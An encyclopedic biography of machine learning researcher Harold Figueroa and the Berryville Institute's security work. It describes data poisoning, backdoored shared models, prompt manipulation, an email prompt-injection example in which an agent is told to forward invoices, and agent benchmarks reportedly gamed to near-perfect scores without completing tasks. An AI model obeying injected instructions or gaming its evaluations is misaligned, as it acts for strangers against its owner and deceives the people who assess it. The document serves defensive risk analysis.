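# Harold Figueroa: machine learning researcher and co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning

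## Figueroa's training and work before the Berryville Institute

Harold Figueroa is a machine learning researcher and a co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group in Berryville, Virginia, that studies the security of machine learning. Before BIML, he studied applied mathematics at Cornell University, wrote sound-analysis software for biologists there, and directed data science at Ntrepid, a private company that sells software to national security agencies. Interest in him comes mainly from BIML's research. On the *Science* page of his website, BIML co-founder Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, lists Figueroa among his collaborators. McGraw says that Google has used the group's 2020 catalogue of machine learning risks for internal analysis, and that the US Air Force has used it in research grant solicitations.

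Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to examples, called training data, instead of writing out its rules. A large language model (LLM) is a machine learning system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A foundation model is a large general model on which others build their own applications. A black box is a system whose users see its inputs and outputs but not the data, design or reasons behind them. Architectural risk analysis (ARA) is a part-by-part review of a system's design to find what could go wrong before anyone attacks it.

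### Applied mathematics at Cornell

Figueroa earned a master's degree at Cornell's Center for Applied Mathematics, according to his short biography on the national security site Lawfare. His research and teaching there covered image and signal processing, numerical optimization, and epidemiology and ecology. Signal processing is the mathematics of cleaning up and measuring things like sounds and pictures. Numerical optimization uses a computer to find the settings that make some quantity as small or as large as possible. Fitting a machine learning system is an example, since the computer adjusts the system's internal numbers until its errors on the training data are small. The biography gives no dates for these studies but places them before a job he had started by 2002.

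It is unclear whether Figueroa finished a doctorate. Lawfare writes that he "worked toward his doctorate", which most naturally suggests that he did not complete it. *Harold Figueroa*, an undated profile on The Org, a site for company organization charts, has nearly the same sentence. The two probably go back to one text, so they count as one piece of evidence. However, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) has "Ph.D." after his and McGraw's names on its title page, but not after the other two authors' names. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's 2024 press release, *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models*, lists the founders with "Dr." before McGraw's name and no title before Figueroa's.

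He might have completed the degree after the biography was written, which would explain the difference. The Lawfare version makes this less likely, because it already describes him as a BIML co-founder and refers to his work for intelligence customers as being in the past. But the sentence about Cornell could have carried over unchanged from the older profile. Cornell's degree records would resolve the discrepancy.

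### XBAT, a program for finding animal calls

After his studies, Figueroa worked at the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, a bird research center. For his work there, his Lawfare biography credits him with "a broadly used software platform" for monitoring the environment through sound, but doesn't name it. The platform is almost certainly XBAT, the Extensible Bioacoustic Tool, which Figueroa began in 2002 in the lab's Bioacoustics Research Program. His colleague Matthew Robbins joined him in 2005, and the two wrote a chapter on XBAT for *Computational bioacoustics for assessing biodiversity* (Frommolt, Bardeli and Clausen, 2008), the proceedings of a 2007 meeting. The Figueroa who co-wrote the chapter is very unlikely to be a namesake, because *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, Bonett and colleagues, 2019) gives the same contact address for him.

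Bioacoustics is the study of the sounds that animals make. A biologist who leaves a recorder running in a forest or under the sea soon has more sound than anyone can sit and listen to, and most of it is wind, water or engines. XBAT's job was to find the calls. The workflow that Figueroa and Robbins described goes roughly like this:

1. The user opens a recording. It can be one file or a collection of files, with a single channel or several (one of their examples has 16).
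2. If noise gets in the way, the user applies a filter that strengthens the frequency band of interest or suppresses the rest.
3. The program draws a spectrogram, a picture of the sound in which time runs across, pitch runs upward and shading shows loudness. Calls appear as shapes that a trained eye can pick out.
4. The user sets up a detector. In one version the user marks a few examples of the wanted call, adds tags and sets a threshold for what counts as a detection. A display shows the effect of these settings, so the user can adjust them before committing to a long scan.
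5. The detector runs through the recording and writes each hit into a log as an "event", which is a pointer to a stretch of time, a channel and a band of frequencies.
6. Other routines measure the acoustic properties of each event, and a classifier can use the measurements to update the event's tags.
7. A biologist goes through the log by hand, moves the boundaries of events, changes tags and adds new events.

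Human marks and automatic marks share one storage format, which Figueroa and Robbins called a key element of the design. This lets a biologist correct a detector's output directly. A programmer can then look for measurements that account for the biologist's tags and build an automatic classifier from those measurements, using the hand-tagged events as training data.

In one of their examples, an automatic scan of a 30-hour forest recording picked out 9,000 songs, about five a minute, from birds including the Common Yellowthroat, the Cerulean Warbler and the Indigo Bunting. Figueroa and Robbins gave no count of missed songs or false alarms, so the example shows how much audio the program could handle, but not how accurately. The chapter explains how work moved through the program, but they left the detection algorithms, including the mathematics for determining whether a sound was a match,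 to future publications.

Much of the chapter concerns a software engineering problem. Every monitoring project needs the same basic functions, such as opening files and drawing spectrograms, and every project also needs something peculiar to its own animals. If each team copies the program and alters its copy, the copies drift apart, and people fix the same bugs several times over or not at all. XBAT had a common core with defined places where a developer could plug in new parts. Figueroa and Robbins wrote the general form of such a part as

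Y = F(X; P)

where X is the sound data, P is the set of parameters that the user can change and Y is the result. The developer supplied F. XBAT handled access to the recording and could generate the on-screen controls for P from a simple description, which spared the developer any graphical programming. In the actual code there was a further input, the "context", for information that a routine needed in order to interpret the other inputs or to keep between one call and the next. A handful of developers had written between 100 and 200 of these extensions by the time of the chapter. Documentation was another matter. Figueroa and Robbins conceded that it barely existed for the programming interfaces, and they were holding back the first full release partly because some interfaces had not had enough use.

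They also wanted biologists and programmers to share one vocabulary, so that "sound", "log", "event", "detector" and "measurement" meant the same thing in conversation, on the screen and in the code. Figueroa and Robbins thought that this prevented misunderstandings, and that putting a biological question into these terms was already a step toward stating it mathematically.

It is harder to establish how widely people used XBAT overall, but at Cornell it supported most of the Bioacoustics Research Program's monitoring projects, on land and at sea, and a number of studies of animal communication. One project surveyed a large area of the Big Woods of Arkansas for evidence of the ivory-billed woodpecker, which many ornithologists believe is extinct. Automatic recorders collected the sound, and the team used XBAT to process the recordings and review them by ear and eye.

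From 2006, anyone could download preview versions of XBAT as free, open-source software, although it ran on MATLAB, a commercial environment for numerical computing. At least one outside group, a speech and signal processing laboratory at Marquette University, built on it. The laboratory's download page offers a package of XBAT filters that its graduate researchers had been developing. One filter uses spectral subtraction, which estimates the background noise and removes it from the recording.

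In *XBAT*, an entry on the website of a US defense program for environmental research, Fristrup (2009) presents the tool as a resource for scientists with very large sets of recordings. This isn't quite an outside endorsement, because Figueroa and Robbins credited XBAT's existence to early support, "financial and otherwise", from Kurt Fristrup and one other person, and the same defense program helped fund it. The National Institutes of Health and the Office of Naval Research were also funders. "Broadly used" seems fair for a specialist tool in a small field, though none of these sources gives a number of users.

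### Ntrepid and the MIRA Lab

Figueroa was still at Cornell when the Vilm meeting took place in December 2007. By the summer of 2019 he was at Ntrepid, and an article by McGraw and colleagues from that year lists both Ntrepid and BIML as his affiliations. His biographies give no date for the move.

The Org's profile of Figueroa, written in Ntrepid's own voice, lists him as the company's Director of Data Sciences. His task was to bring advances in machine learning, the language sciences and network science (the study of how people or things connect) into Ntrepid's products. He led a growing team and dealt with customers, business partners and academics. Lawfare describes what looks like the same job in nearly the same words, without naming the employer, and adds that the products had "applications in intelligence".

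On the *Business* page of his website, McGraw lists Ntrepid among his active investments and describes it only as a private corporation that creates advanced security technology. Ntrepid's *Products* page, addressed to the national security community, advertises tools for "managed attribution", which means controlling what a website can learn about its visitors. Every browser and operating system leaves recognizable traces, often called a digital fingerprint, and an investigator who visits a target's website from a government computer may reveal the investigation. Ntrepid's patented Nfusion platform lets agencies manage those traces. The page lists uses including special operations and open-source intelligence, the gathering of information from publicly available material.

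Some of Ntrepid's government work has been secret. Defense One's *Military software to spread pro-American propaganda online* (2011) describes a $2.76 million contract from US Central Command, the military command for the Middle East, for software to run false online identities on foreign social networks. Up to 50 operators could each control up to 10 identities. Nextgov's *Military using social media to connect to terrorists* (2011) quotes a Central Command spokesman as saying the technology supported "classified blogging activities" on foreign-language websites outside the United States. Both articles draw on reporting by *The Guardian*. Figueroa's biographies do not connect him with this contract, and he may not have been at Ntrepid in 2011. The contract is relevant here only because it shows why such a contractor's work can be hard to trace. The published accounts of his job omit which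 products his own team contributed to, which agencies used them, and how well the methods worked.

In its 2024 press release, BIML introduced Figueroa as the previous director of the Machine Intelligence Research and Applications (MIRA) Lab and identified the lab's owner only as "an intelligence community contractor". The owner was probably Ntrepid, which fits that description. Lawfare described his former work as "machine intelligence research efforts for intelligence applications", which is close to the lab's full name, and the rest of Lawfare's sentence closely follows the Ntrepid profile.

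Still, this is an inference. Ntrepid's profile of him doesn't mention a lab, and the press release doesn't mention Ntrepid. He could have run a lab at another contractor in the more than four years between the 2019 article and the press release, and the undated biographies don't rule that out. A patent or technical paper naming both the lab and the company would confirm the inference.

Victor Shepardson and McGraw also had ties to both Ntrepid and BIML. In their 2019 article, McGraw and colleagues list both affiliations for Figueroa and his co-author Shepardson. McGraw was chairman of Ntrepid's board when he helped found the institute in January 2019, and he still held the post that June, when The Parallax interviewed him for *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)* (2019).

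## The founding of the Berryville Institute and Figueroa's role there

BIML began in 2019, when Gary McGraw, newly retired from the software security business, started reading machine learning papers with a few colleagues. Figueroa was a member by that summer. Most of this account comes from McGraw, chiefly from a 2024 interview with Rik Farrow for USENIX, an association for people who build and study computer systems. He spoke much more there about his own path than about Figueroa's.

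### McGraw's return to machine learning

McGraw worked on AI before he worked on security. At Indiana University he studied under Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who works on analogy and creativity. His dissertation was about how to work out the style of a few sample letters and design the rest of the alphabet to match. He also worked on neural networks, machine learning systems built from many simple connected units, and told Farrow that his first publication, in 1989, was about one.

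In 1995 McGraw joined the software security firm Cigital, by his own account knowing nothing about security. An early project there, funded by a US military research grant, was to automatically detect buffer overflows, exploitable errors in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. McGraw became Cigital's chief technology officer in 2001 and stayed through its sale to Synopsys in 2016. According to his website, he resigned from Synopsys in January 2019.

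After retiring, McGraw had time to find out what had changed in machine learning over 30 years and how people could claim so much progress. "We started reading papers at the edge", he told Farrow. The readers concluded that the people building deep neural networks (networks with many layers) knew nothing about security, and decided that they had to write something about it. McGraw did not say who "we" were at that point, so it is only a guess that Figueroa was involved from the first week.

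BIML says on its results page that it began by reviewing the existing scientific literature on the security of machine learning. McGraw's description of neural network researchers as "completely clueless" is therefore too strong if it means that nobody was studying the subject. BIML's own criticism on that page is narrower. It says that early researchers had mostly taken an "operations security" approach, which means protecting a system that already exists. Its example is Nicolas Papernot, who applied Saltzer and Schroeder's famous computer security principles to machine learning. BIML thought that this did not go far enough into design.

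With a spam filter, for example, someone with an operational view would protect the finished filter and its stored data from tampering. A designer would start earlier, asking where the example emails will come from, whether a spammer could insert some, and what information is lost when the filter turns an email into numbers. BIML wanted to ask these design questions about machine learning, as McGraw had done for two decades with ordinary software.

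The exact starting date is slightly uncertain. In his July 2026 CV, McGraw (2026) dates the institute to spring 2019, a little later than the January date in The Parallax's interview. Perhaps the reading began in January and the organization took shape in the spring. The CV also lists McGraw as BIML's chief executive from spring 2016, but this must be a slip, because he was still at Cigital then and gives 2019 as the founding year elsewhere on his website.

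How Figueroa became involved can only be inferred. The most likely link is Ntrepid, where he worked and whose technical advisory board McGraw chaired from 2016 to 2020.

### Who the founders were

McGraw, Figueroa, Victor Shepardson and Richie Bonett wrote BIML's August 2019 article and its January 2020 report. Shepardson was also at Ntrepid in 2019. Bonett grew up in Berryville and was then at the College of William and Mary in Virginia. By 2024 he was an engineer at Verisign, which runs part of the internet's address system.

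In its January 2024 press release, however, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) named McGraw, Figueroa, Bonett and Katie McMahon as its founders and did not mention Shepardson. McMahon is a former vice president of the music recognition company Shazam and holds patents in speech recognition and other fields. The table compares the press release with the author lists in McGraw's CV, the latest of which is for *No Security Meter for AI*, a BIML paper from May 2026.

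| | 2019 article | 2020 report | January 2024 report | "Founder" in 2024 press release | May 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGraw | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Figueroa | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bonett | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shepardson | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| McMahon | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The press release names as founders the same four people who wrote the report it announced. Whoever drafted the release may have described the team at that time as the founders. If so, McMahon probably joined after 2019, and Shepardson had probably left by 2024. But McMahon could have been there from the beginning without working on the early publications.

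The date of her arrival is uncertain. Her first BIML byline in McGraw's CV is from January 2024. McGraw told Farrow that she "has become a local here in Berryville", which is weak evidence that she came later.

Bylines can't establish who founded the institute, because they only show who worked on a text. They can omit a founder who wrote nothing and include a researcher who joined later. For instance, the security researcher Dan Geer wrote a 2024 essay with McGraw and Figueroa, but BIML does not count him among its founders. Incorporation papers would be better evidence, since they often name an organization's first directors, although someone can help start a research group without becoming a director.

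Little of this affects Figueroa. He co-wrote both early publications, BIML's press release called him a founder, and his Lawfare biography describes him as a co-founder. Both descriptions probably rely on information from him or BIML, so they aren't independent, but no other account contradicts them.

### Friday meetings and free reports

BIML's members meet on Fridays to read and discuss scientific papers. Each meeting covers a few new papers, according to BIML's results page, and the group then adds them to a public annotated bibliography. By 2024 the bibliography had hundreds of entries, each with the group's opinion of the paper. McGraw told Farrow that people complained they couldn't read 300 papers and wanted to know which to start with, so BIML also keeps a list of the top five.

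BIML's reading occasionally leads to a larger piece of work, which it gives away. McGraw and colleagues released the 2020 report under a Creative Commons Attribution-Share Alike license, which lets anyone copy or adapt the text, even commercially, as long as they credit the authors and release their own version on the same terms. Readers once had to register to get the 2026 paper, but a Mastodon post carried by the news aggregator PulseAugur announced that it was "no longer reg walled". The post came from the account "cigitalgem", which is almost certainly McGraw's (his initials are G.E.M.).

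BIML also tried to reach people through a video series, *BIML in the Barn*, which it made in 2021 and 2022. It's unclear whether Figueroa appears in it, because BIML's listing gives only the title and the years.

In 2021 the institute also took on three college and high school interns, to build a link with universities and teach students about machine learning security early. A BIML announcement reposted by Lynn (2021), in *Introducing a BIML University Scholar*, sets out the work of one of them, a senior at the University of South Alabama. For a $2,000 scholarship, the student would:

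- document the research interests of the university and of BIML in machine learning security
- cross-reference the two to find where they overlapped
- draw up a list of 10 to 15 possible joint projects.

A university faculty member and a BIML researcher would supervise the student together. The announcement does not name the BIML supervisor, who could have been Figueroa.

### Size, legal form and money

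BIML is very small. Its reports have had four authors each, and at least one author, Bonett, had a job elsewhere in 2024. McGraw, the institute's chief executive, called himself "officially retired" in the interview with Farrow.

McGraw notes on his website that BIML is a 501(c)3 in Virginia. This US tax category covers charities and many research and educational bodies. These organizations pay no income tax on their charitable work and can't distribute profits to owners.

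The one sizeable grant on record came from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, which recommended $150,000 for research led by McGraw. Its team working on potential risks from advanced AI hoped that the money would advance the field of machine learning security. The grant had three purposes:

1. To build a taxonomy of known attacks on machine learning. BIML published one in May 2019. It covers attacks on the learning algorithms themselves and leaves out attacks on the surrounding software frameworks or on the chips.
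2. To explore a hypothesis about representation and risk. Representation here means the form in which a system encodes its inputs, outputs and internal information.
3. To carry out an architectural risk analysis of machine learning systems, which BIML published in January 2020.

The work on representation went more slowly. In 2024 McGraw told Farrow that the field badly needed a science of representation, and that BIML had some "crazy ideas" about it but nothing it was willing to stand behind yet.

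Open Philanthropy's announcement is undated. The purposes match BIML's first year closely, which might suggest an early grant, but the money could also have arrived later to continue work already underway. Either way, $150,000 would pay for perhaps one experienced researcher for a year. It couldn't have supported four people from 2019 to 2026, so BIML must have had other income or relied heavily on unpaid work. Most US charities file public tax returns that list their income, their officers and what they pay them, and BIML's returns would be the best place to check. (Very small charities can file a short notice instead, with almost no financial detail.)

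BIML is described in the Mastodon post as a "completely independent" nonprofit. That seems right in that it doesn't belong to a company or a university, but McGraw, its chief executive, has commercial interests in the same field. According to his CV, in 2026 he joined the technical advisory board of Starseer, which builds tools for observing and intervening inside neural networks. In June 2026 Tim Schulz of Starseer was a guest on the podcast that McGraw hosts for BIML. None of this is evidence that Starseer pays for BIML's research or influences its conclusions, but McGraw's independence is a separate question from the institute's.

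### Figueroa's current role

McGraw told Farrow in the interview that Figueroa "now is a full-time BIML guy." The January 2024 press release had already described his MIRA Lab post as a past position, so he had probably left intelligence contracting by then.

"Full-time" might mean that BIML paid Figueroa a full salary, or only that he had no other job and spent his working week on the institute's research. Given what is known of BIML's finances, the second seems at least as likely. McGraw did not describe any of the other members as full-time.

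The latest evidence of Figueroa's involvement is his authorship of *No Security Meter for AI*, which McGraw's CV dates to May 13, 2026. BIML's newsletter of the same day, also titled *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), presents it as the institute's latest publication but doesn't name the authors. The byline is good evidence that Figueroa was still doing research with BIML in the months before May 2026. It doesn't establish that he was still full-time, because Bonett, who is also an author, had an outside job when McGraw described the team in 2024.

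The order of the names may also indicate how much Figueroa contributed. For BIML's two articles in *Computer*, a magazine of the IEEE Computer Society, the CV lists McGraw first and everyone else alphabetically. For BIML's own publications of 2020, 2024 and 2026, the names after McGraw aren't alphabetical, and Figueroa is always second. In many fields a high place in the list reflects a large contribution, so he may have been McGraw's main collaborator on BIML's own publications. BIML might also have ordered the names for another reason, such as seniority.

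McGraw does most of BIML's public speaking. In March 2026 he revived his security podcast, *Silver Bullet*, which BIML now produces and sends to its newsletter subscribers. Figueroa was not a guest on any of the five episodes from March to July. McGraw was also the only speaker listed for a seminar at Purdue University on November 11, 2026, which had the same title as the May paper, *No Security Meter for AI*. Figueroa's visible role at BIML is as a co-author, and his only title in these sources is co-founder.

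## The security articles and reports Figueroa co-wrote

Figueroa co-wrote four BIML publications on machine learning security: a four-page magazine article from August 2019, two long risk analyses from January 2020 and January 2024, and a paper on measurement from May 2026. Each has several authors, so Figueroa put his name to every claim in them but didn't necessarily write each one. McGraw has also explained the work in interviews, but the views he gave there are his own.

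### Six kinds of attack

In their 2019 article, McGraw and colleagues sorted known attacks on machine learning by what the attacker does and which part of the system the attacker goes after. A manipulation attack changes how the system behaves. An extraction attack gets secret information out of it. Either can target the input, the training data or the model itself, which gives six categories:

| Target | Manipulation | Extraction |
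|---|---|---|
| Input | Altering a stop sign so that a vision system reads it as a speed limit sign | Working out a patient's medical details from the dose that a model recommends |
| Training data | Feeding abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, until it produced bigoted posts | Recovering private records from a model that learned from them |
| Model | Publishing a free model with hidden behavior for others to adopt | Copying a company's secret model by studying its answers |

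Most of the research literature was about input manipulation, also known as adversarial examples. There were few published cases of model manipulation, but the authors thought it deserved attention because developers often adapt free downloaded models to their own tasks (transfer learning), so one manipulated model could end up in many products.

In their 2020 report, McGraw and colleagues compared these categories with a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, which also classified defenses and consequences. They considered their own version simpler and better suited to securing a particular system. Neither scheme explains why the attacks work, but the authors hypothesized that the reason had to do with representation, or how a system encodes information.

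### The representation hypothesis

The hypothesis is that unstable representations make a system easy to attack. Developers usually test a system on examples held back from training. This shows whether the system has only memorized its training data. However, the held-back examples come from the same source as the training data, so a system can score well on them and still handle unfamiliar inputs badly, and an attacker can look for those inputs.

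McGraw and colleagues argued that this problem had already come up in other fields, such as image deblurring. Blurring weakens some parts of a picture much more than others. A program that tries to restore the weakest parts will also magnify any noise in them.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that blurring multiplies one part of a signal by 1 and a second part by 0.001. The second part's true value is 2, so without noise the camera would record 0.002. Noise adds 0.01, and the camera records 0.012. To undo the blur, the program divides by 0.001 and gets 12, which is wrong by 10. If the program had replaced the second part with 0, it would have been wrong by only 2.

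More generally, if the true value is x, the blur multiplies it by s and the noise is n, the program recovers

(s·x + n) / s = x + n/s

so its error is n/s. For the strong part, where s is 1, the same noise causes an error of only 0.01. Throwing a part away causes an error of x, so this is worthwhile only when n/s is bigger than x. With noise of 0.0001, the error in the weak part would be 0.1, and the program should keep it.

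The authors thought that machine learning systems should use this knowledge. Raw inputs contain a lot of variation that is irrelevant to the task, and a system learns some of it along with the useful information. As a result, a little noise can make an image classifier label a turtle as a rifle. One proposed defense is to transform the inputs to reduce the irrelevant variation. Another is to score each input by how typical it is of the training data, which would warn the operator when the system is extrapolating. The authors added, under the heading "Wild speculation", that animals already do something similar, since human hearing, for instance, covers only a limited band of frequencies.

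The article doesn't list who wrote which parts. Figueroa may well have written the deblurring passage, since he had studied image processing and numerical optimization, and the filters in XBAT strengthened some frequencies and suppressed others. But the result is standard, and any of his co-authors could have known it.

The article proposed the hypothesis but included no experiment to test it. The analogy is also limited because blurring of this kind is a linear operation, so a program can calculate exactly which parts it weakens. Neural networks aren't linear, which makes it much harder to tell which parts of an input are safe to discard. An attacker who knows what a filter removes can also put the disturbance in what remains. Figueroa and his co-authors recognized a version of this problem in their 2020 report, which lists an attacker's knowledge of the filtering scheme as a risk.

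### The 2020 analysis of a generic system

For the 2020 report, McGraw and colleagues diagrammed a generic machine learning system with nine components and considered what could go wrong in each. They matched the diagram to Google's neural translation system to show how it fits a real product. The last column of this table gives the number of risks they listed for each component.

| Component | In Google's translation system | Risks |
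|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | Google's internal text collections, including Wikipedia articles and news sites | 13 |
| Dataset assembly | Pairing sentences in two languages and splitting words into pieces | 8 |
| Datasets | A training set and a test set | 7 |
| Learning algorithm | Neural networks that encode one language and decode into the other | 11 |
| Evaluation | BLEU, a standard automatic score for translation quality | 7 |
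| Inputs | Sentences in the source language | 5 |
| Model | Millions of learned numbers, plus settings | 5 |
| Inference algorithm | The Google Translate service | 6 |
| Outputs | Sentences in the target language | 7 |

That is 69 risks. The authors added ten for the system as a whole, including the risk that people stop paying attention after too many false alarms. The total should be 79, but the report gives it as 78, probably because two of the inference risks share the number 3.

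The first three components, which all concern data, have 28 of the risks. The authors wrote that data are the most important thing to consider when securing a machine learning system, and that the learning algorithm is much less of a risk. Their top ten were:

1. Adversarial examples: inputs, often with tiny changes, that cause a wrong answer.
2. Data poisoning: tampering with the data from which a system learns.
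3. Online system manipulation: gradually retraining a system that keeps learning while in use.
4. Transfer learning attack: compromising a base model that others adapt.
5. Data confidentiality: extracting sensitive training data from a model.
6. Data trustworthiness: relying on unsuitable sources or faulty sensors.
7. Reproducibility: accepting results that nobody can repeat.
8. Overfitting: memorizing the training data instead of learning something general.
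9. Encoding integrity: distorting the data while preparing them.
10. Output integrity: changing an answer on its way to the user.

Several of these don't need an attacker. In one of the report's examples, an image classifier receives technical data from the camera along with each picture. If the dog photos are all high-resolution stock images and the cat photos mostly come from Facebook memes, the classifier may learn to tell the two kinds of file apart and ignore the animals. The authors included ordinary engineering mistakes because they think an unreliable system can't be secure.

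The report lists data poisoning under datasets, with the label "data:1:poisoning", but the authors say that an attacker can target any of the first three components. For example, someone might publish false medical data and wait for a developer to collect it. The authors advise engineers to ask what fraction of the training data an attacker could control.

The report doesn't label any control as a remedy for poisoning. Under datasets, it suggests checking that the training, validation and test sets resemble one another. This wouldn't catch someone who poisoned the raw data before the developer divided them up, because all three sets would contain the poison. The general controls for the earlier components look more useful:

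- protect the data sources
- look for outliers and impossible values before training
- keep a history of changes to each dataset.

Checking for outliers should catch crude tampering, but it is much less likely to catch an attacker who makes the false records look ordinary. The authors warn that subtle poisoning is hard to spot. This part of the report gives engineers a good question to ask about who controls the data, but it doesn't give them a dependable defense.

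### Shostack's assessment and the limits of a design review

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modeling (working out in advance what could go wrong with a system), reviewed the 2020 report in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*. He called it an important step toward systematic security analysis of machine learning, but had several criticisms of the list:

- Some risks overlap. He couldn't tell which problems belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage".
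- The entries are of different kinds. Some are things an attacker could do, others are failures, and others are the consequences of failures.
- Some of the names are odd. Tampering with input data, for instance, comes under "trustworthiness".
- It's unclear how a team should use the list. He compared it with STRIDE, a short list of six threat types that engineers can go through in a meeting, and thought that BIML's analysis looked like a much longer project.

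Shostack described the difficulties with individual risks as "challenges, not fatal flaws", and pointed out that someone could test how well the document works for its intended readers. He expected it to suit specialists in machine learning security better than machine learning engineers or general security staff. He first complained that the document didn't tie its top ten to the long list, but added a correction when he saw that it did. He also seems to have treated the ten system-wide risks as separate from the 78, although the count reaches 78 only if it includes them.

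BIML came closest to replying by using his nickname for the list, "the BIML-78", in the abstract of its 2024 report. That report kept the format of a long list organized by component with a top ten, so BIML evidently didn't think the length was a serious problem.

A more basic limitation is that any design review can show where a system might fail, but not how often it fails or whether a control works. For example, the 2020 report warns that a translation system might learn from web pages that it translated itself. The risk entry says this was rumored to have happened to Google Translate, while the entry for the control states it as fact. Either way, an engineer worried about this would have to sample the training text to find out how much of it came from a machine, then train the system with and without that text to find out whether removing it helps.

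The order of the top ten also rests on the authors' judgment, as they give no probabilities or estimates of damage. They put adversarial examples first, although they say the subject gets disproportionate attention.

### The 2024 report on large language models

In January 2024 Figueroa and his co-authors applied the same method to LLMs. They identified 81 risks in LLM applications and the foundation models underneath them, according to the summary of their report reproduced in jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024). Of these, 23 are inside the black box, where an application's developer can't see them. Dark Reading's (2024) main point was that this lack of visibility was the root cause of more than a quarter of the risks.

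In his interview with Farrow, McGraw described three stages that happen inside the black box. The network first learns to predict text by training on a huge unlabeled collection of it. People then fine-tune the network with examples of the answers they want. Finally, the company that built the model writes prompts that steer its behavior. A business that builds a customer service tool on this model can test the tool's answers and limit what it can access, but can't check which websites the model learned from.

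Seven of the top ten risks come up in the interview:

- recursive pollution, BIML's name for errors that grow when models train on the output of earlier models, which is first on the list
- data debt, or the errors that remain because the datasets are too big to check
- improper use, such as relying on text prediction for medicine
- prompt manipulation, or wording a request so that the model gets around its restrictions
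- poison in the data
- data ownership, including lawsuits over books and articles used in training
- encoding integrity, which is harder to check in an LLM because the model builds much of its own encoding.

Duo's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’* also mentions the opacity of the model's architecture as a significant risk.

The authors argue that people choosing a foundation model have no useful measurements to compare and little evidence about which model suits which job. If companies opened the black box, they say, users could choose more sensibly and manage the risks hidden inside. They therefore want governments to regulate both how people use foundation models and how companies build them, especially what they build them from. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning wanted the rules to cover black-box foundation models first, then their downstream uses.

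This position is in the report's summary, so Figueroa shares responsibility for it. McGraw told Farrow that the report has a suggestion for regulators on each of the 23 risks. He compared disclosure to the ingredient list on a can of food. A buyer could then ask why a company had put 4chan, a notoriously abusive message board, into its model.

Disclosure would help with some of these risks much more than others. A list of sources would let a buyer avoid a model trained on 4chan and help a publisher find out whether a company had used its books, but it wouldn't reveal a few poisoned pages on a respectable site. McGraw also accepted that knowing the sources wouldn't explain how a model works. A public list might also help attackers choose which sites to poison. Companies could reduce that danger by giving the full details only to a regulator, but then buyers would have to trust the regulator's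 judgment.

### Systems that act as agents

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or running programs, instead of only producing text for a person to read. The 2024 list was for LLM applications in general, which raises the question of how much of it applies to agents.

Prompt manipulation becomes more dangerous with agents. An agent that manages someone's email might receive a message from a stranger that says "forward the latest invoices to this address". If the agent obeys, it uses the owner's permissions on behalf of someone who has none. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. McGraw and his guest Tim Schulz discussed it in connection with agents on a 2026 episode of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast.

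In the older list from 2020, McGraw and colleagues had warned that bad things happen when a system mixes data with commands, which is what goes wrong in the email example. They also adapted ten general security principles to machine learning. One of these, least privilege, means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its job, and it suggests a partial remedy. An agent that can read email but can't send it couldn't forward the invoices, although it would also be less useful.

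However, neither list seems sufficient for an agent. In the generic system of 2020, the process ends with an output. An agent's output may be an action that changes the world, and the result becomes its next input, perhaps hundreds of times. Reviewing an agent properly would mean treating its tools, permissions and memory as components, and asking who approves irreversible actions.

### No Security Meter for AI

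The May 2026 paper, *No Security Meter for AI*, addresses how to tell whether a system is secure, a question that a list of risks leaves open. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that even what it means to measure an AI system's security was still unsettled, and that organizations faced overlapping frameworks with little agreement on where to start.

The paper's answer is that no single score is enough. Schneier (2026) quoted its executive summary in *On AI Security* under the words "Good report". The summary argues that benchmarks (standard tests that score AI systems) don't work even for measuring capabilities, and that security is harder still to measure because it is an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts of a system work together.

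In its newsletter, BIML gave reasons to distrust benchmarks. Once a test is public, its questions can leak into training data. BIML also cited UC Berkeley research that found eight prominent agent benchmarks could be exploited to get nearly perfect scores without completing a single task. Even a security score earned without cheating may measure the wrong thing, because a model could be excellent at finding flaws in other people's software and still follow a malicious instruction hidden in an email.

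These are good reasons not to rely on one number, but "benchmarks don't actually work" is too strong. The Berkeley result shows only that a system can get a high score by cheating. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and also found serious technical and conceptual shortcomings, but concluded that benchmarks could improve a great deal if their designers worked out what can and can't be measured and used better probabilistic metrics. Much of this advice would also apply to security benchmarks.

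BIML draws its alternative from the history of ordinary software, comparing AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when people concentrated on buffer overflows and penetration testing (hiring someone to break in). The AI equivalents are prompt injection (planting instructions in the text that a model reads) and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. McGraw complained to Farrow in 2024 that nobody can reach security this way, because a failed attack doesn't show that the next one will fail.

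Software companies later added code analysis and design reviews, and eventually began measuring their practices with standards like the Building Security In Maturity Model. Figueroa and his co-authors think a similar approach will "probably" work for AI. In the meantime, they recommend using good assurance processes and cleaning up "WHAT piles", which seems to be their term for the masses of data that go into a model.

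A process standard is much easier to apply than a test of security itself, because a company can check whether it reviews its designs and tracks its data. But a company could follow every step and still release an insecure system. To find out whether the approach works, someone would have to compare the security failures of companies that follow it with those of similar companies that don't.

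## The essay Figueroa co-wrote on control of training data

In *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off*, McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024) argued that a few large companies were fencing off training data that had once been open to anyone. They called the result "data feudalism". Lawfare published the essay on July 10, 2024, about six months after BIML's report on LLMs.

Figueroa put his name to the whole essay, as he did with the BIML publications, but he may not have written every part. All of his known writing has co-authors, so a talk or article by him alone, if one exists, would be better evidence of what he thinks.

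### From open data to private data

An LLM needs trillions to tens of trillions of data points, and the authors thought that the quality and quantity of the data mattered much more than improvements to the software. Their argument goes roughly like this:

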